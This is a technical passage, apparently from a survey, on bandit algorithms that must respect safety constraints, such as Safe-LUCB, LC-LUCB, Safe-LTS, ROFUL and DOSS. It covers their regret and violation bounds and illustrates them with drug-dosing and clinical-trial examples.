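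The advantage depends on such arms existing. Liu and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound on simple regret of order $d/\sqrt{\kappa_* T}$, where $d$ is the number of unknown parameters and $\kappa_*$ is the inverse of the slope at the best action. The problems used to prove it place every action on the same flat stretch of the curve, so no arm is more informative than the others. Their algorithm MULOG, which always samples where its slope-weighted uncertainty is greatest, matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. Existing low-regret methods reach the same order on average if they recommend a random past action, so exploring without regard to reward does not improve the rate in these worst cases.

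## Keeping regret low when every action must be safe

Without a safety limit, a low-regret learner explores to find out which actions give the most reward. When every action must be safe, it must also find out which actions are safe, and it can try only those already in its certified safe set. The best safe action usually starts outside that set. Until the learner can certify that action, every round adds to its regret, even if it already knows each action's expected reward exactly.

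### Safe-LUCB

Amani and colleagues' Safe-LUCB adds safety to LUCB, the standard optimistic method for linear bandits, whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}\log T$. The actions form a convex set with the zero action in its interior. In the original version, the learner measures only rewards, because the cost vector is a known linear transformation of the reward vector. Managing demand on a power grid can have this form, since customers' behaviour determines both the cost of supply and whether the grid stays within its operating limits.

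The algorithm has an opening phase and then a loop.

1. For the first $T'$ rounds, the learner plays random actions from a small region that is safe under every parameter vector allowed by its prior bounds.
2. In each later round it updates its estimate, the confidence set and the certified safe set from all the data so far.
3. It plays the certified action with the highest optimistic reward, then returns to step 2 with the new result.

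Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary LUCB with a restricted choice of actions. The random phase ensures that every direction is covered, since optimistic play concentrates on promising actions and can leave other directions almost unmeasured, including one the learner needs to certify the best action. The information from a trial grows with the square of the action's size, so a learner confined to actions a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many trials for the same information.

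Amani and colleagues tested this phase on a problem with two unknown numbers. After 1,054 random rounds, the certified set included the best action when optimistic play began. When they skipped the random phase, the certified set still excluded the best action at round 50,000.

### Two sources of regret

Write $x^*$ for the best safe action, $\theta$ for the true reward vector, and $\tilde\theta_t$ for the vector in the confidence set that makes the chosen action $x_t$ look best. The regret of one round splits into two parts:

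$$\langle x^*, \theta\rangle - \langle x_t, \theta\rangle = \underbrace{\langle x_t, \tilde\theta_t\rangle - \langle x_t, \theta\rangle}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\langle x^*, \theta\rangle - \langle x_t, \tilde\theta_t\rangle}_{\text{safety}} .$$

The learning term is how much the learner overestimates the reward of the action it plays. It is at most $2\beta_t\|x_t\|_{A_t^{-1}}$, twice the confidence width at that action. Each trial narrows the width in the direction tried, and a standard argument shows that the widths sum to at most order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, whichever actions the learner plays.

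In ordinary LUCB the safety term is never positive. The learner could have chosen $x^*$, whose optimistic value is at least its true value, so the action it chose has an optimistic value at least that high. This argument fails if $x^*$ is not in the certified set. Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the regret of safety.

To bound it, they consider a scaled-down copy $\alpha x^*$ of the best action. Let $w_t$ be the safety margin at $x^*$, meaning the confidence width of its cost. The copy is certain to be in the certified set if

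$$\alpha\,\big(c(x^*) + 2w_t\big) \le \tau .$$

One margin allows for overestimating the cost, and the learner adds the other for caution. Since $c(x^*)\le\tau$, the scale $\alpha = \tau/(\tau+2w_t)$ always satisfies the condition. If rewards are at most 1, the safety term is then at most $1-\alpha \le 2w_t/\tau$.

In the three-drug example, the best action is drug A at dose 1. A margin of 0.1 lets the learner certify a dose of $1/1.2 = 0.83$, and it loses at most 0.17 per patient because of the limit.

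### On the boundary and inside it

When the best action's cost equals the threshold, as for drug A, no amount of data brings it into the certified set. The learner can only reduce the margin. After $T'$ random rounds the margin is of order $1/\sqrt{T'}$, so, leaving out constants and logarithms, total regret is about

$$T' + \sqrt{T} + \frac{T}{\sqrt{T'}} .$$

For a million rounds, three lengths of the random phase give these values:

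| Random rounds | Loss in random play | Learning | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 33,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 21,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 104,200 |

The best length is of order $T^{2/3}$, which gives total regret of the same order. Little of that regret comes from learning the rewards.

If the best action instead has a positive safety gap, the learner can certify it as soon as $2w_t$ is no larger than the gap. This takes a number of random rounds proportional to $\log T$ divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the length of the random phase. After that, the safety term is never positive, and total regret is of order $\sqrt T\log T$, as in LUCB. Amani and colleagues add that if the learner intersects each confidence set with all the earlier ones, the certified set never shrinks, and the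 length of the random phase no longer depends on $T$.

To choose the right length for the random-play phase, the learner must know the gap or a lower bound on it. A variant, GSLUCB, estimates a lower bound during random play and stops once the phase is as long as that estimate requires. GSLUCB has no separate regret proof. On 20 simulated problems with 15 arms, it did much better than a learner that assumed a gap of zero and came close to one that knew the gap.

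Safe-LUCB's $\sqrt T$ guarantee for convex action sets applies only when the safety limit excludes no better action. The guarantee requires the best safe action to be strictly inside the limit, and if an unsafe action were better, a small step towards it would raise the reward and still be safe. This argument fails for a finite list of arms, where the best safe arm can be strictly inside the limit while a better arm lies outside it.

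Amani and colleagues left open whether any method could improve on $T^{2/3}$ at the boundary, and later work did improve on it. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) obtained $\sqrt T$ regret for the special case in which the cost and reward vectors coincide. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020), which mainly studies a lower limit on each round's reward, also describes a modified algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$ in Safe-LUCB's setting. The extra regret came from separating exploration from reward-seeking, and a learner can avoid it by doing both at once.

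### A larger bonus in place of random play

LC-LUCB, the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, has no random phase. It is for problems in which the learner measures rewards and costs separately, with means between 0 and 1. The available actions may change from round to round, as they would if each patient were different, but a starting action $x_0$ with known reward $r_0$ and known cost $c_0<\tau$ is always among them. In each round the learner plays the certified action that maximises

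$$\langle x, \hat\theta_t\rangle + \kappa\,\beta_t\|x\|_{A_t^{-1}}, \qquad \kappa = 1 + \frac{2(1-r_0)}{\tau-c_0} .$$

LC-LUCB multiplies the reward bonus by $\kappa$ and leaves the confidence set for costs at its usual width. With $\kappa=1$, this would be ordinary optimism inside the certified set. The larger bonus leads the learner to try uncertain actions at the edge of the certified set, and these trials extend the set.

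The value of $\kappa$ follows from comparing a loss with a bonus. Suppose $x^*$ is not yet certified, and consider the points $(1-\gamma)x_0+\gamma x^*$ on the line from the starting action to the best one. If $w$ is the safety margin at $x^*$, the learner can certify such a point for some share

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\tau-c_0}{\tau-c_0+2w} .$$

Stopping short of $x^*$ loses at most $(1-\gamma)(1-r_0)$ in reward. One unit of the bonus covers the error in the reward estimate, and the remaining $\kappa-1$ units add at least $\gamma(\kappa-1)w$. For the bonus to make up for the loss, $\kappa-1$ must be at least $2(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$. The margin $w$ cancels because the loss and the bonus both grow with it, so the same factor works in every round.

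With this factor, the optimistic value of the chosen action is never below the true reward of $x^*$, and the safety term is never positive. The cost of safety appears in the learning term instead, because the learner now overrates its actions by more. With high probability, regret is at most

$$\kappa\,\beta_T\sqrt{2dT\log(1+TL^2/\lambda)},$$

which is of order $\big(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\big)d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms.

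### Two starting actions

The ratio $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$ compares the reward the learner might gain by leaving the starting action with how much room it has to experiment. For example, the threshold and the starting action's reward could both be 0.5, with a starting cost of either 0.1 or 0.45. The last four rows of the table assume a best reward of 1 and a safety margin of $w=0.1$.

| | Starting cost 0.1 | Starting cost 0.45 |
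|---|---|---|
| Room below the threshold | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Ratio $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$ | 1.25 | 10 |
| Bonus factor $\kappa$ | 3.5 | 21 |
| Certified share of the way to $x^*$ | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Reward at that point | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Reward given up | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Extra bonus at that point | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The regret bound is six times as large for the second starting action, and the practical difference can be greater. A learner that never left the starting action would lose at most 0.5 per round. With two unknown numbers in each vector, noise of scale 0.1, all lengths bounded by 1, $\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the LC-LUCB regret bound falls below an average of 0.5 per round after about 3,500 rounds for the first starting action and about 208,000 for the second. Actual regret may be far lower than these worst-case bounds, but they suggest that a trial should begin well below its safety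 limit if it can.

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm and a long enough run, some problem has regret of at least $d\sqrt T/(8e^2)$, which is the usual price of learning rewards. Safety sets a separate minimum, which applies whenever it is the larger of the two:

$$\frac{1}{21}\cdot\frac{1-r_0}{(\tau-c_0)^2} .$$

Detecting a cost difference of $\tau-c_0$ takes about $1/(\tau-c_0)^2$ noisy trials, and each trial close to the starting action can add up to $1-r_0$ to the regret. For the two starting actions above, the safety minimum is 0.15 and 9.5, respectively. This minimum does not grow with $T$, and with $d=2$ the regret from learning rewards exceeds even the larger value after about 79,000 rounds.

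The upper and lower bounds therefore differ on how long the effect lasts. The ratio multiplies $\sqrt T$ for the whole run in the upper bound, while a starting action close to the limit adds only a fixed amount in the lower bound. No one has shown that this multiplication is unavoidable, and Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the square in the lower bound is the correct power. The lower bound rules out learning when the room below the threshold is as small as $1/\sqrt T$ and $r_0$ is at most a half, because some problem then has regret proportional to $T$.

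### Sets with a path from the starting action

LC-LUCB's proof relies on the points between $x_0$ and $x^*$, so the action set must be star-convex around $x_0$, meaning that it contains the whole line segment from $x_0$ to each of its actions. Every convex set that contains $x_0$ is star-convex around it. The set of possible doses of the three drugs is also star-convex, because it consists of three line segments that meet at zero.

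The shape of the set also affects how hard the computation is. Finding the action with the highest optimistic reward can be intractable even in a convex set, because the optimistic reward is a convex function, and maximising such a function is hard in general. The problem is easy if the set consists of finitely many lines from $x_0$. A convex function on a line segment is highest at one of the ends, so the learner only has to find the furthest certified point on each line and compare these points with $x_0$.

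Pacchiano and colleagues also relax some other assumptions. With several safety limits, the starting action's smallest margin below any limit replaces $\tau-c_0$. If the starting action's reward and cost are unknown, the learner first plays it repeatedly to estimate them. This adds regret of order $\log T$ times the larger of $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)^2$ and $1/(1-r_0)$.

Some choices have no intermediate points. A surgeon, for example, cannot perform a tenth of an operation. For such cases, Pacchiano and colleagues weaken the promise. Their algorithm OPLB chooses a probability for each action and then draws one at random, and the limit applies to the expected cost of the draw:

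$$\sum_a \pi_t(a)\,c(a) \le \tau \quad\text{in every round } t .$$

The learner chooses randomly between $x_0$ and $x^*$ instead of playing a point on the line between them. The regret is then of the same order, with the same factor $\kappa$, and the action set can have any shape. For $K$ unrelated arms, a simpler version called OPB has regret of order $\big(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\big)\sqrt{KT}$ and never needs to mix more than two arms at a time.

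This guarantee is much weaker than round-by-round safety. Since no mean cost exceeds 1, the learner can choose an untried operation with probability $(\tau-c_0)/(1-c_0)$ in the first round. That probability is 44% when the starting cost is 0.1 and 9% when it is 0.45. If the untried operation's true mean cost is 0.9, choosing it with 44% probability gives an expected cost of 0.46, which satisfies the limit of 0.5, but 44% of patients would undergo an operation whose mean cost is nearly twice the limit.

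In a simulation with four arms, Pacchiano and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 while keeping the starting arm's cost at zero. OPB kept its expected cost within the limit, but its regret rose as the lower threshold left less room to experiment. They also extend the method to non-linear rewards and costs, again only for limits on expected cost. When costs are non-linear, there may be a safe action that the learner cannot safely test.

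### Exploring by random perturbation

Safe-LTS, the algorithm of Moradipari and colleagues, explores through Thompson sampling, which means that the learner draws a random reward vector near its estimate and acts as though it were the true one. In each round the learner draws

$$\tilde\theta_t = \hat\theta_t + \beta_t A_t^{-1/2}\eta_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is random noise, and plays the certified action that is best for $\tilde\theta_t$. The starting action is zero, with no reward and no cost.

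Ordinary Thompson sampling needs the noise to reach 1 in any given direction with some fixed probability, so that the drawn reward vector is optimistic often enough, though not in every round. In the safe version this is too little noise, because the actions certified as safe early on are small and even an accurate reward vector gives them low values. Moradipari and colleagues therefore require the noise to reach $1+2LS/\tau$, where $LS$ is an upper bound on any action's reward. If rewards are at most 1, this is LC-LUCB's factor $\kappa$ for a starting action with $r_0=c_0=0$.

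The regret is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, the same as for Thompson sampling without a safety limit. This is $\sqrt d$ times LC-LUCB's bound, but the learner solves only a convex problem in each round because the reward vector is fixed once drawn.

Safe-LTS had regret of the same order as a Thompson sampler that knew the true safe set, over 10,000 rounds on 20 random problems with four unknown numbers in each vector. It also had lower average regret than Safe-LUCB over 30 random problems. The theory requires enlarged noise throughout, although this should become less necessary as the certified set approaches the true one. When Moradipari and colleagues steadily reduced the noise during the run, regret fell further, but they have no proof for this version.

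They also tried optimism inside the certified set without a random phase. With the ordinary bonus, it generally did badly because it did not extend the certified set enough. When they enlarged the bonus by the factor $1+2LS/\tau$, it beat Safe-LTS on many problems but did poorly on one they examined closely, and they concluded that it does not achieve $\sqrt T$ regret in general. However, Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) later proved in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* that the same factor does guarantee regret of order $d\sqrt T$. The poor result probably reflects the simulation's limited run or simplified confidence set.

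Pacchiano and colleagues compared LC-LUCB with Safe-LTS on star-shaped action sets in 3, 5 and 10 dimensions, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, averaging over ten runs. LC-LUCB had lower regret in every case, and both methods had higher regret when the threshold was low. Safe-LTS has a guarantee only for convex sets, and the star-shaped sets were not convex, but LC-LUCB also did better in a second test on round, convex sets.

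### Choosing a direction first

LC-LUCB and Safe-LTS fix their enlargement factors in advance from worst-case bounds, so they may explore more than a particular problem requires. Hutchinson and colleagues avoid a fixed factor by choosing an action's direction and size separately. When rewards are linear and the best reward is positive, the best action in any promising direction is the largest safe one, so the hard part is finding the right direction.

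The ROFUL algorithm uses two versions of the safe set. The optimistic set contains every action that might be safe, and the certified set contains only actions that are surely safe. The learner finds the action with the highest optimistic reward in the optimistic set, then scales it down until it lies in the certified set. Without the scaling, this method would be doubly optimistic play, in which the learner may violate the safety constraint but tries to keep the total violation small.

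After the trials at dose 0.1, each of the three drugs has a margin of 0.5 on both its benefit per unit and its harm per unit.

| Drug | Largest dose that might be safe | Highest possible benefit at that dose | Largest certified dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

ROFUL selects drug A and gives it at 0.67. As results accumulate, the optimistic value of A falls from 3 towards its true value of 1, and once it drops below 1.4 the learner tries B. Drug C could compete only if its confidence margins were four times as wide, and they widen so slowly during the trial that the learner will in practice never return to C.

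ROFUL's regret is also of order $d\sqrt T$, but it does not multiply its bonus by a fixed factor. Its regret bound is lower than the fixed-factor method's when the prior bound on the reward vector is loose and the safety limit is mild. In simulations with ten random directions and 30 trials per setting, ROFUL had lower average regret for thresholds between 0.25 and 1. For thresholds between 0.05 and 0.25, the two methods had similar average regret, and the fixed-factor method's regret varied less from trial to trial.

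Separating the two choices also leads to a stronger result for easy problems. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in reward between the best safe action and the best safe action in any other direction, which is 0.4 for the three drugs. If $\Delta$ is positive, ROFUL plays wrong directions only on the order of $d^2\log^2 T/(\tau^2\Delta^2)$ times. After that, the learner only has to learn the largest safe size in the right direction. PD-ROFUL, a variant that is given $\Delta$, uses this to reduce regret to order $d^2/\Delta + \sqrt T$ for a fixed threshold. The $\sqrt T$ term remains because the learner is still increasing the size of its actions toward the safety limit.

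When the action set consists of a moderate number of lines, an elimination method called Safe-PE has a regret bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$. Safe-PE runs in phases of doubling length and drops directions with low estimated reward. But its bound is proportional to $1/\tau^2$, compared with $1/\tau$ for ROFUL, and ROFUL had lower regret in a ten-direction simulation even though its bound grows faster with $d$.

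### Cheaper decisions

Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) point out in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* that the optimistic methods with regret of order $d\sqrt T$ must solve an NP-hard problem in each round for general convex action sets. The usual simplification makes the problem tractable but raises the regret to order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, which removes their advantage over Thompson sampling. Safe-LTS solves one optimisation problem per round, compared with $2d$ for the simplified optimistic methods, but the curved boundary of its certified safe set slows the solver.

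The S-COLTS algorithm replaces the curved boundary with flat ones. It perturbs the estimated costs as well as the estimated rewards, then solves the resulting problem with linear constraints. From that solution, it searches along the line towards the starting action until it finds a point in the certified set. Regret remains of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, with no constraint violations.

If each estimated cost receives its own noise, each additional limit makes the noise more likely to rule out the actions that the learner most needs to try. In simple experiments by Gangrade and Saligrama, the learner picked such actions less often as the number of limits grew. S-COLTS therefore draws one random vector, adds it to the reward estimate and subtracts it from every cost estimate. With a constant probability, this makes the best safe action look both better and safer, and the regret bound then depends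 on the number of limits only through a logarithm.

S-COLTS does not need to know the cost of the starting action. It first plays that action about $1/(\tau-c_0)^2$ times, up to logarithms, to estimate the room below the threshold. Its regret bound contains the factor

$$1+\frac{r(x^*)-r_0}{\tau-c_0},$$

which has the actual value gap of the starting action in place of the worst case $1-r_0$. If the best safe reward is only 0.6, a starting action with reward 0.5 and 0.05 of room has a factor of 3, compared with 11 when the best reward is taken to be 1. Gangrade and Saligrama note that a factor of this kind appears in every known regret bound for round-by-round safety.

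### Where the certified set grows

After any random opening phase, all these methods extend the certified set mainly in directions where predicted reward is high. In the three-drug trial, drug C's certified dose stays near 0.18 even though 0.2 is safe, because nothing the learner could find out about C would make it the best choice. This keeps regret low, since patients on C would gain much less than patients on A. But if drug A later proved unsuitable for some patients, doctors would have little information from the trial about safe doses of the alternatives.

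Like other methods for low regret, Safe-LUCB, LC-LUCB, Safe-LTS, ROFUL and S-COLTS have no rule for ending a trial. None of them checks whether the data are already enough to identify the best action with a required confidence. Safe-LUCB ends its random phase at a set time, but it then continues to choose actions.

PD-ROFUL comes closest. Hutchinson and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total number of plays in wrong directions stays below a limit that the learner can calculate if it knows $\Delta$. Once the learner has played one direction more often than that, it must be the right direction, and the learner commits to it. The limit is far too large to be a practical stopping rule. It is about 64 million plays for the three drugs, with noise of scale 1, exact prior bounds on the lengths of the two vectors, $\lambda=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and a run of a billion rounds.

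## Keeping regret low when violations are counted rather than forbidden

A learner that must never play an unsafe action needs a starting action with room below the safety limit, but some problems have no such starting action. In *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2024) describe a drug that must be given with a proportional dose of a second drug to offset its side effects. Giving neither drug is safe but exactly on the limit, so LC-LUCB and similar methods have no room to experiment.

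A softer formulation lets the learner play unsafe actions and adds up how far each play exceeds the threshold. This makes sense when a small excess does only a little harm. If the limit on infections is 21% and a drug causes them in 22% of patients, then for every hundred patients who receive the drug while the learner finds this out, about one more suffers an infection than the limit allows. The formulation would be wrong for a power grid that fails as soon as the load passes its limit.

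### Why safe rounds earn no credit

The learner now has two totals to keep small. One is the violation $V_T$, which counts a safe round as zero. The other is a regret that treats rounds in the same way:

$$R_T^+ = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\, r(a^*) - r(a_t)\big).$$

Regret needs the positive part, as violation does, because an unsafe action can give more reward than the best safe one. Suppose a doctor alternates between doses of 1.5 and 0.5 of drug A from the three-drug example. The average benefit and average harm are both 1, as if every patient had received the best safe dose, so both totals would be zero without the positive parts. Over a hundred patients, taking the positive parts gives a violation of 25, from the fifty who took too much, and a regret of 25, from the fifty who took too little.

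Positive parts protect individual patients only if they are applied to the action the learner actually plays. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) and *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) apply them to the expected cost of a random choice. In the earlier example of a harmless and a dangerous arm with a limit of 0.2, a learner that gives each patient the dangerous arm with probability 0.2 then has no violation, even though a fifth of the patients receive that arm. Stradi and colleagues use the expected cost because their benchmark is the best random mix of arms, and even that benchmark's violation would grow in proportion to $T$ if they counted the arms drawn. Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing the learner with the best single safe arm.

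### Doubly optimistic play

The method of Chen and colleagues for $K$ unrelated arms is optimistic about both reward and safety.

1. The learner plays each arm once.
2. It computes a lower confidence bound on each arm's mean cost and an upper confidence bound on its mean reward.
3. Every arm whose lower cost bound is at or below the threshold is eligible.
4. The learner plays the eligible arm with the highest upper reward bound, then returns to step 2.

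An arm stays eligible until the data show that it is unsafe, whereas Safe-LUCB and LC-LUCB allow an action only once the data show that it is safe.

To see why the learner plays each bad arm only about $\log T$ times, let $w = \sigma\sqrt{2\log T/N}$ be the margin of error after $N$ plays of an arm, and suppose that every confidence interval contains its true mean. The best safe arm is then always eligible, because its lower cost bound is at most its true cost, which is at most $\tau$. This holds even if its true cost equals $\tau$, when a cautious learner can never certify that the arm is safe.

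Now consider an unsafe arm $a$. Its average cost is at least $c(a) - w$, so its lower bound is at least $c(a) - 2w$. The arm can stay eligible only while $c(a) - 2w \le \tau$, which means

$$N \le \frac{8\sigma^2 \log T}{(c(a)-\tau)^2} .$$

A similar argument covers an arm with less reward than $a^*$. Since $a^*$ is eligible and has an upper reward bound of at least $r(a^*)$, the learner plays $a$ only while $r(a) + 2w \ge r(a^*)$, so

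$$N \le \frac{8\sigma^2 \log T}{(r(a^*)-r(a))^2} .$$

If an arm is both unsafe and inferior, the smaller of these two limits applies, so the larger gap determines how soon the learner stops choosing it.

Chen and colleagues sharpen the constant by using bounds like those in kl-UCB. For large $T$, the expected number of plays is at most about

$$\frac{\log T}{\max\{D(r(a), r(a^*)),\; D(c(a), \tau)\}},$$

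where the first divergence counts only if $a$ has less reward than $a^*$, and the second only if $a$ is unsafe. They also prove a lower bound with the sum of the divergences in place of the maximum, for success-or-failure rewards and costs that are independent of each other. For an arm that is both unsafe and inferior, the method may therefore use up to twice as many plays as necessary, because it never combines the two kinds of evidence. A further bound, which does not depend on the gaps, limits the total loss to order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ when each round costs the larger of its lost reward and its excess cost.

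Chen and colleagues tested the method on response and infection rates from a trial of a rheumatoid arthritis drug, with a limit of 21% on infections. The last column of the table applies the formula to a run of 50,000 patients.

| Dose | Response | Infection | Status | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 36.0% | 16.0% | safe, inferior | 446 |
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 25.9% | unsafe, inferior | 317 |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 18.4% | best safe dose | most |
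| 150 mg | 46.5% | 20.9% | safe, slightly inferior | no effective limit |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 29.3% | unsafe, highest response | 566 |

The learner gives up the 25 mg dose mainly because few patients respond to it. Ruling it out by infection rate alone would take about 1,575 patients. The 300 mg dose has the highest response rate, so the learner can exclude it only on the basis of its infections, and by then the total excess is about 47 infections. The learner cannot distinguish 75 mg from 150 mg in a run of this length, but choosing the wrong one lowers each patient's chance of response by only 0.4 percentage points. Summed losses are therefore a better measure here than a count of wrong choices.

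In 500 simulated runs, regret and the number of unsafe plays stayed well within the theoretical bounds. Thompson sampling for rewards did better than upper confidence bounds. Sampling does not work for safety, because if the best arm's cost is exactly at the threshold, a random draw will often exceed the threshold and exclude the arm, so regret grows in proportion to $T$. The most successful version instead judged safety by a low quantile of the Bayesian estimate.

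Another simulation compared doubly optimistic play with two methods designed for random mixes of arms. The best arm was exactly at the safety limit of 0.5, and an unsafe arm with the same reward was above it at 0.6. Over 50,000 rounds, doubly optimistic play used the unsafe arm about 550 times, close to the 537 that the formula gives. The other two methods each used it at least 8,000 times.

In *Constrained learning in the bandit setting*, Chen (2024) tracks regret and violation separately and obtains logarithmic growth in both for a finite set of arms.

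### A continuous range of actions

Gangrade and colleagues extend the method to linear bandits whose safe set is an unknown polytope, a region with flat faces. For example, if a doctor may combine the three drugs, the safe combinations form a polytope with four corners: no drug, and each drug alone at its largest safe dose.

Their algorithm, DOSS, makes an action eligible if at least one parameter vector in the confidence set would make it safe. For a single limit, this means

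$$\langle x, \hat\mu_t\rangle - \beta_t\|x\|_{A_t^{-1}} \le \tau,$$

the condition for the certified safe set with the margin subtracted instead of added. The learner then plays the eligible action with the highest optimistic reward. If the confidence sets contain the true parameters, the action $x_t$ loses at most $\rho_t = 2\beta_t\|x_t\|_{A_t^{-1}}$ in reward and exceeds the limit by at most the same amount. These widths sum to order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, so both totals have bounds of that order. The bounds do not depend on how much room any starting action has, unlike the regret bounds for round-by-round safety.

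Gangrade and colleagues prove a much smaller bound on regret. In a polytope the best safe action is at a corner, where $d$ of the limits hold exactly. DOSS also plays corners, but of a polytope that is merely compatible with the data. If it picks the wrong set of $d$ limits, the resulting action is well outside the safe set or clearly inferior, so it can look attractive only while $\rho_t$ is at least some fixed gap $\Xi$. The squares of the widths sum to order $d^2\log^2 T$, which allows at most about $d^2\log^2 T/\Xi^2$ such rounds. When DOSS picks the right limits, its optimism places the corner on or beyond the true one, and the reward is at least that of the best safe action. The result, under mild conditions on the polytope and the noise, is

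$$R_T^+ = O\Big(\frac{d^2\log^2 T}{\Xi}\Big), \qquad V_T = \tilde O(d\sqrt T),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

Almost all the remaining error is therefore violation. Suppose the learner has settled on drug A and knows its harm per unit, whose true value is 1, to within 0.1. An optimistic learner gives a dose of $1/0.9 = 1.11$, which exceeds the limit by 0.11 and has no regret. A cautious learner gives $1/1.1 = 0.91$ and loses 0.09 in benefit, with no violation. The margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ in both cases, so the optimistic learner's total violation and the cautious learner's total regret both grow like $\sqrt T$.

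An earlier version of the work, *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022), shows that large violations are rare. If the learner counts only the excess beyond a tolerance $\epsilon$, the total violation is of order $d^2\log^2 T/\min(\Xi,\epsilon)$, for every tolerance at once. With a finite list of actions, total regret and total violation are both of order $\log^2 T$ without any tolerance, because the learner no longer has to locate a corner exactly.

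The same paper compares a simplified version of the algorithm with Safe-LTS on a two-dimensional problem with one unknown limit and a best safe reward of 2 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, averaged across 30 runs, doubly optimistic play had almost no regret and a total violation of about 800, or 0.08 per round against a limit of 0.5. Safe-LTS avoided violations but had a regret of more than 7,000, over a third of the 20,000 reward available. The difference probably varies a lot between problems, since Moradipari and colleagues found that Safe-LTS had regret of the same order as a learner that knew the safe set.

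The simplified version must solve $(2d)^{U+1}$ convex problems in each round when there are $U$ unknown limits, so it is practical only when $U is small. The perturbed linear programs of Gangrade and Saligrama match its regret and violation with less computation.

### Lower bounds on regret and violation together

DOSS has small regret but larger violation, and LC-LUCB has the reverse. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can keep both total regret and total violation logarithmic on every polytope, even when every wrong corner is far worse than the right one.

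The proof uses a single drug whose benefit equals its dose, with a limit of 0.25 on harm. Suppose its harm per unit is either 0.495 or 0.505, so the largest safe dose is about 0.505 or 0.495, respectively. After 10,000 patients at a dose of 0.5, with noise of scale 1, the learner can estimate the average harm only to within about 0.01, but the two possibilities differ by 0.005. If the harm per unit is 0.495, these doses add about 50 to the regret. If it is 0.505, they add 25 to the violation. Changing the dose reduces one of these losses and increases the other. In general, a difference of order $1/\sqrt T$ is too small to detect reliably in $T$ rounds, and it adds about $1/\sqrt T$ per round to the regret or the violation, so the larger of the two expected totals is at least of order $\sqrt T$ on some problem.

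*Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues, 2025) finds the same rate when the constraint is a minimum. A film platform recommends titles from several providers to viewers who ask for different genres, and each provider must earn a minimum average revenue across all genres. For each genre, the learner chooses the probability of recommending each provider. Violation is the sum of the providers' expected shortfalls under these probabilities, so it does not measure the revenue from individual recommendations.

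Their lower bound starts from one problem with three providers and three genres and changes a single unknown revenue slightly. For any learner, at least one of the resulting problems has

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T^+ + V_T] \ge \text{constant} \times \sqrt T .$$

On the original problem, any learner that performs reasonably on all problems must also have regret of at least order $\log T$. Two algorithms come close to these limits. OLP is optimistic about both revenue and the constraints, and has regret of order $\log^2 T$ and violation of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. OPLP is pessimistic about the constraints and has the two rates reversed. It needs no known starting choice, because whenever no choice passes its pessimistic test, it is optimistic about both revenue and the constraints, as OLP is. If every provider earns strictly more than its minimum under the best plan, OLP's regret and violation are both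 of order $\log^2 T$.

Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, calculates how much regret a learner must incur to keep violation within a given limit. The calculation uses two problems. In both, the learner chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and receives a known reward of $x$. An action is safe if its cost is at most zero, and the cost is $\rho(x-1)$ in the first problem and $\rho x$ in the second. The learner knows the slope $\rho$ but not which problem it faces, and it observes the cost with normal noise of scale $\sigma$. The best action is 1 in the first problem and 0, the only safe action, in the second.

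Suppose the learner guarantees an expected violation of at most $B$ on both problems, and set $\rho = 2B/T$. In the second problem, violation is $\rho$ times the sum of the actions, so the guarantee keeps the average action at or below 1/2. Any action gives the same evidence about which problem is the true one, since the two costs always differ by $\rho$. If the evidence is weak, the learner must also choose low actions in the first problem, where they cost reward. Comparing the probabilities of the data under the two problems gives

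$$\frac12 \le \exp\Big(\frac{T\rho^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{T}},$$

with the regret measured in the first problem. Substituting for $\rho$ and squaring gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \ge \frac{T}{4}\exp\Big(-\frac{4B^2}{\sigma^2 T}\Big).$$

If $B$ is a fixed multiple of $\sqrt T$, the exponential is a constant and regret grows in proportion to $T$. Conversely, a learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ must allow violation of order $\sigma\sqrt{T\log T}$. For $\sigma = 1$, the bounds are:

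| Rounds | $\sqrt T$ | Least regret if violation is at most $\sqrt T$ | Least violation if regret is at most $\sqrt T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 46 | 90 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 4,579 | 1,175 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 457,891 | 13,986 |

At 10,000 rounds, the bound still permits both totals to be below $\sqrt T$. The logarithm matters only in longer runs.

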